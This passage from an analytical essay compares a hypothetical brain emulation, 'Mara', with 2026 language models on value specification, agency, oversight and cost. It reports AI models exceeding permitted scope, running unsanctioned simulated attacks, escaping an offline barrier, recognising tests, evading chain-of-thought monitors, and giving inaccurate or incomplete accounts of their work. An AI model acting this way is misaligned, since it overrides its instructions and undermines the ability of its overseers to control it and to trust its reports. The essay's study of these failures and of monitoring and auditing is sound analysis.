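Something similar could happen inside an honest emulation project. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Its designers knew the wiring but not the strengths of the connections, so they set the strengths by training the model to detect movement in film clips. The trained model reproduced known properties of real fly neurons. This worked well because researchers can say exactly what counts as detecting movement correctly. If engineers filled the gaps in Mara's prefrontal cortex in the same way, they would need to specify what counts as good judgement in order to score the model's performance, and copying her was supposed to make that unnecessary.

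The engineers could instead train the missing parts to imitate Mara's recorded behaviour. But then, as with the digital twin, nobody would know how those parts would behave in situations the recordings didn't cover. The more gaps the engineers fill by training, the less reason there is to expect the result to share her character. It might act exactly like Mara for half a minute, then gradually turn into something else as it learned.

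One objection is that brain research has given AI companies very little so far, and their systems have improved quickly without it. People who accept the argument reply that neuroscientists don't yet understand the brain well enough for their findings to be useful to AI companies. That may be true, but it is hard to test before someone makes the dangerous discovery. The harm also depends on whether AI companies will still need brain research by then.

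Others think researchers could copy a brain without understanding it, as Hanson's comparison with porting software suggests. A project that only mapped wiring would produce enormous files but no theory of learning, and an AI company could do little with the files. This is a good defence of mapping, but to run the map, engineers also need the rules by which neurons respond and connections change. Any team able to copy a whole brain could presumably have copied a small piece of cortex some years earlier.

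A project could also keep its partial results secret until it had a complete person. It would have to do so for many years, even as some of its large staff left for other jobs. Today's researchers, by contrast, publish their recordings and wiring maps so that other teams can use them.

A partial emulation needn't be dangerous. A model of a crawling worm threatens nobody, and a human emulation with fixed connections would forget too much to seize power. But neither would be useful to the governments, which want a mind that can learn for a century. It is hard to see how anyone could build one without first knowing how a brain learns.

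The claim that parts will come first is better supported than the claim that they will do harm. Every model in the table above covers a part of a brain or a few of its abilities, and nothing suggests that human brains will be different. So if the governments are ever offered a copy of Mara, it will probably be incomplete. Suppose the engineers have mapped her brain, taken some learning rules from mice and fitted the rest by training. They want ten more years to do it properly, but a competitor is six months behind. The copy remembers her daughter's birthday and laughs at the right moments. To wait, the officials would have to turn down someone who, as far as they could tell from talking to her, was Mara.

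## Emulated people and the AI systems of 2026 compared

If the officials turned down an incomplete Mara, they would still have to do something about advanced AI. Their competitor is building a de novo AI, and they could build one too. The officials therefore have to compare the faults of an emulated person, such as a conscience that power might weaken, with the faults of a de novo AI.

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm worried about a machine that had a formula for a goal and followed it literally. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which companies train first to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and then to give answers and finish tasks that graders score highly. Nobody writes them a formula for happiness. To predict what people write, they have to learn in some detail what people want, resent and forbid, and they can usually explain why killing everyone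 painlessly is a bad way to end suffering. The dispute has therefore moved from whether a machine can learn what people want to whether it will act on what it has learned.

### The argument over GPT-4

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which started a long debate. He asked whether GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that year, showed that part of the problem of specifying values was easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had said.

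Barnett distinguished between understanding, identifying and caring about human values. A machine understands human values if it can work out what people would approve of, even if it lies about this or keeps quiet. Designers have identified human values if they have a function they can consult to judge any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. Having such a function would roughly solve the value specification problem. A machine cares about human values if it tries to bring about the outcomes that people value.

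Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted that machines would understand human values, and that it had always thought making them care would be hard. But he argued that MIRI had also called identification hard. In 2016 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He thought this was a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

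GPT-4 wouldn't have made that mistake. It generally did what people meant, and gave sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett concluded that designers could soon use a model's answers as the missing function. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers.

According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers replied that they had always thought the hard part was making an AI care, and that GPT-4's good answers were no evidence that it did. Their slogan was that the genie knows but doesn't care. Barnett answered that the essay behind the slogan was instead about the danger of a machine that cares too exactly about a badly written goal. He also suspected that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only when it was too late to help. In 2010, somebody remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English",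 and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this was well said.

Barnett seems right about the history, and he said himself that it mattered much less than what people should believe now. Critics had a better objection on that second question, about how hard the machine searches. Suppose a function rates plans as well as a sensible person would and is badly wrong about only one plan in a million. Someone who uses it to rate ten plans will almost never get a bad rating. An optimizer that considers a billion plans will get about a thousand, and if the function overrates some of those plans enough, the optimizer will pick one of them. So a function that is good enough for an assistant might not be good enough for a powerful optimizer.

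### Knowing the limits and exceeding them

By 2026, companies were using language models as agents that worked for hours with little supervision, so there was more evidence about how models act on what they understand.

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had also become less prone to laziness, the company's term for giving up when a task gets hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that balancing persistence against staying within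 limits is still difficult.

The clearest evidence that such models understand their limits comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unsanctioned attack on simulated targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it did so after the testers had told it that anything they hadn't listed was off limits. It sometimes concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope but went ahead anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

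The woman carrying boxes in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example would have filled gaps in her instructions with what her employer would want, but Astra treated supposed gaps in its instructions as permission. However, the testers had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The tests harmed no real systems.

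Some incidents did reach real systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described several kinds of overreach in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round restrictions on data. Some cases involved American government agencies' websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it found did very little harm and were much less serious than incidents it had disclosed in July and September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports the July disclosure, that Claude had hacked three organisations during testing, and similar admissions by OpenAI, Google and Meta.

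These episodes don't quite fit either side of the 2023 debate. The models understood their instructions and knew that people didn't want what they were doing. But they weren't obviously pursuing some alien purpose, since they mostly seem to have been trying too hard to finish the task. One explanation is that the value specification problem has moved into training, where graders may reward finished tasks more reliably than restraint, so that the model learns the graders' priorities instead of the company's. Another is that training has given the models aims nobody intended. Both explanations predict much the same behaviour in the tests, but companies would need to respond to them differently.

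### How developers rate their own models

Companies publish system cards, reports on what a new model can do and what is wrong with it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

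One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four grounds for this: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training it actually used, and direct tests of the models. It concludes from two of these only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

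Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. Suppose each of the four had a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of missing a badly misaligned model. All four would miss it once in 625 cases. But three of them depend on how models behave, and a model that recognised tests might get past all three together. If those three always failed together, the review of its training would be the only separate check, and the chance of missing the model would rise to one in 25. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The governments would have the same difficulty with Mara, who knows that they test emulations.

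OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment has got worse.

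These ratings come from companies that want to sell the models, much as if Mara had written her own reference. Anthropic even included Claude's review of its risk assessment. Outsiders sometimes agree with the ratings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepted a "low" rating for a later Anthropic model, but objected strongly to the company's decision that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for speeding up AI research.

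### Whether a trained model is an agent

The principal-agent problem arises only when an agent has private knowledge and interests of her own. The models of 2026 have private knowledge in the relevant sense, since a user whose report leaves out the obstacles has less information than the system that did the work. Nobody knows whether the models have interests, but this may hardly matter to the user, because an agent can wrong you while pursuing exactly the goal you hired him for, as a builder does when he bribes an inspector so that your house is ready on time.

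Companies now write instructions for their models, much as an employer writes a staff handbook. OpenAI calls its instructions the Model Spec. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a recent revision builds it around five values: be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency and act with care. It tells the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and to check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. It also ranks the sources of instructions. Some rules come from the Spec alone and nobody using the model can change them, while users can override others. So the company has decided whose agent the model is, which the governments had trouble doing for Mara. Anthropic's equivalent puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

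These documents work as well as they do because the reader has common sense. The Golem Genie couldn't have followed an order to act with care. But a reader who understands the handbook may still not follow it, as the restaurant owner's manager showed.

Some remedies for disloyal employees carry over, and monitoring does up to a point. In September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got past the barrier and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Under the deterrence condition, catching the agent counts only if it happens in time, and two and a half hours would be about ten days for an emulated person running at a hundred times human speed.

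Outside auditors can be used in both cases too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot scheme in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes. Companies and auditors need these rules because auditors are also agents with interests of their own, and one who hopes for a job at the company may go easy on it.

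Wages don't carry over well to AI models, but training takes their place, and it is a more powerful tool than any employer has. If a manager keeps giving the fish order to her cousin, the owner can fire her but can't remove her affection for him. A company can retrain a model that oversteps. But retraining may only teach the model to overstep less visibly, just as a teacher judged by test scores may learn to raise scores without teaching any better.

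Barnett has suggested treating badly aligned AI systems as we treat each other. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects such systems to seek legal rights and then pursue their own aims within existing institutions, by getting jobs and trading their labour for property. Both sides could gain without sharing values, as people do when they hire a plumber. This takes the principal-agent view of AI further than most people would. Stuart Armstrong's objection to Hanson's argument about clever agents applies here too, because contracts protect people only while somebody can enforce them. We can learn little about Barnett's suggestion from the incidents of 2026, since nobody had offered those models a lawful way to pursue their aims.

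### What an emulated person would cost

In the LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder argued that it probably would not, mainly because emulations would arrive too late and cost too much.

According to the memo, human emulation is decades away without help from very advanced AI. It quotes Schons's guess that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars, and that a human one will come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. The date for the human emulation has an error of 20 to 50 years. The memo also says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, will probably arrive within five to ten years.

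AGI would speed up the work, but researchers would still need 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons change, because each batch of cultured neurons takes one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. Each stage depends on the one before, so the total is between 7 and 20 months. According to the memo, about six months would be very optimistic and more than a year is likely. Unless everyone stopped improving de novo AI in the meantime, it would already be more capable than the emulated person by the time she started work.

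The cost estimate is based on the amount of information in a brain. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computers must hold the state of each one in memory all the time. The memo's estimate is that this takes between 1 and 3.5 petabytes. An H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of them. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with a central estimate of $40,000.

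The simulation's speed is limited because all the chips have to finish one step, covering a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, before any can start the next. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds for each step, and the calculations alone take about 11. At ten times they would have only 10, which is too little. At a hundred times they would have 1 microsecond, about as long as it takes one chip to send a message to another and get an answer.

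Mara was supposed to run at a hundred times human speed. The memo, if right, changes much of what the governments hoped for and feared from her.

| | At 100 times human speed | At 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Her working time in a calendar year | 100 years | 5 years |
| Work to review each Friday | Almost 2 years | 5 weeks |
| Her lead over others who start six months later | 50 years | 2.5 years |
| Calendar time to watch ten years of her life | About 5 weeks | 2 years |

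A slower Mara would be much less useful but much easier to supervise. At the central estimate, running her for a year would cost about $350 million, and running 100 copies would cost $35 billion. A thousand staged tests of an hour each would cost only about $8 million at five times human speed, so the governments could afford many short tests. Watching one copy for ten years of her own time would cost about $700 million, but only tests of that length would reveal the slow changes in character that matter most.

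These figures are rough. The memo's writer says they used Claude extensively for the estimates, and the calculation assumes a detailed model of every neuron, run on chips designed for other work. The memo cites a 2020 estimate that the brain's useful computation might take about a thousandth of the computing power of that detailed simulation. But reaching that figure would probably mean training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, so the governments would again be relying on a trained imitation. The memo's writer thinks this could work for a few seconds of behaviour, but doubts that it would capture how someone's beliefs change over months or years.

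The memo also addresses the fear that partial progress would speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* holds that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad. The memo estimates, based on neuroscience's small role in AI so far, that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. This is reassuring about the average result, but the fear was of a single discovery about how the cortex learns, and past progress is weak evidence about that risk.

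According to the memo, the remaining case for emulation depends on governments agreeing to halt AI development long enough to build one. It gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10 percent chance that politics would permit such a halt, so a 1 percent chance of both. These numbers are guesses, but the delays of 2026 were far shorter than an emulation would need. Late in the year, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and not a response to any incident, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

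### Whether a model is easier to trust

The memo claims that people can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing the model. This would count against Mara even if she were cheap and available tomorrow. A copied person might be effectively drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has experienced, and might not keep behaving well in them.

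The point about effort is hard to dispute, but the point about visibility is weaker. Engineers could record every neuron in an emulation just as they can record every number in a language model, and in both cases the difficulty is working out what the recordings mean. People can easily read a model's chain of thought, though OpenAI's November results suggest that it may become less reliable. For now this still gives models an advantage, since nobody can read even an unreliable version of Mara's thoughts.

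On motives, Mara has the better claim. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, supports her, although it is about AI and doesn't discuss emulation. It argues that a machine could do the useful things that curiosity, fairness or empathy lead people to do without having those feelings, whereas some people expect any very intelligent machine to develop them because they are useful. A curious person digs up an odd patch of ground because she wants to know what is there. A machine could dig there because it calculated that odd patches repay digging often enough. Similarly, a chess player protects her pawns when this helps her win, and growing fond of them would not help her.

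No one could persuade the machine to enjoy being curious, either. If it wanted only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, it could correctly foresee that it would enjoy curiosity but make fewer cubes, so it would decline. The page concludes that machines that don't start with some care for such things won't grow to care about them.

The same reasoning applies to honesty. Mara keeps promises partly because she would be ashamed to break them. A machine might keep its promises only because others would cooperate with it less if it broke them, so it would have no reason to keep them once it no longer needed help. In the deterrence condition, the machine's loyalty would come from the penalty, while some of Mara's would come from *v*.

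How far this applies to language models depends on whether they acquire the beginnings of human motives from training on human writing. That writing comes from people who kept promises and felt ashamed, so a model may have picked up some of their motives along with the descriptions. According to the page, language models might come to value some things for their own sake, as humans did. The behaviour of the 2026 systems fits models that have absorbed some human scruples but drop them when they interfere with a task. People do this too, like the leaders in the Swiss experiment who broke a rule they had just endorsed.

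A corrupt human ruler usually wants a world with people in it, if only to rule them, and societies have long experience with corrupt people. A powerful machine with unintended motives might have no use for people. This is a strong reason to prefer Mara if the governments mainly fear extinction, but she looks much less attractive if they mainly fear a permanent tyranny, since she could want one for ordinary human reasons.

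The governments could also get human motives without copying anyone. The memo points out that living people with AI tools could do the oversight, and it estimates that a senior expert costs about $200 an hour. The biological Mara would be slower than her emulation, but if the memo is right, the difference would be a factor of five rather than a hundred. She would also still have a body, a salary and a daughter, and the two years of vetting would apply to her directly.
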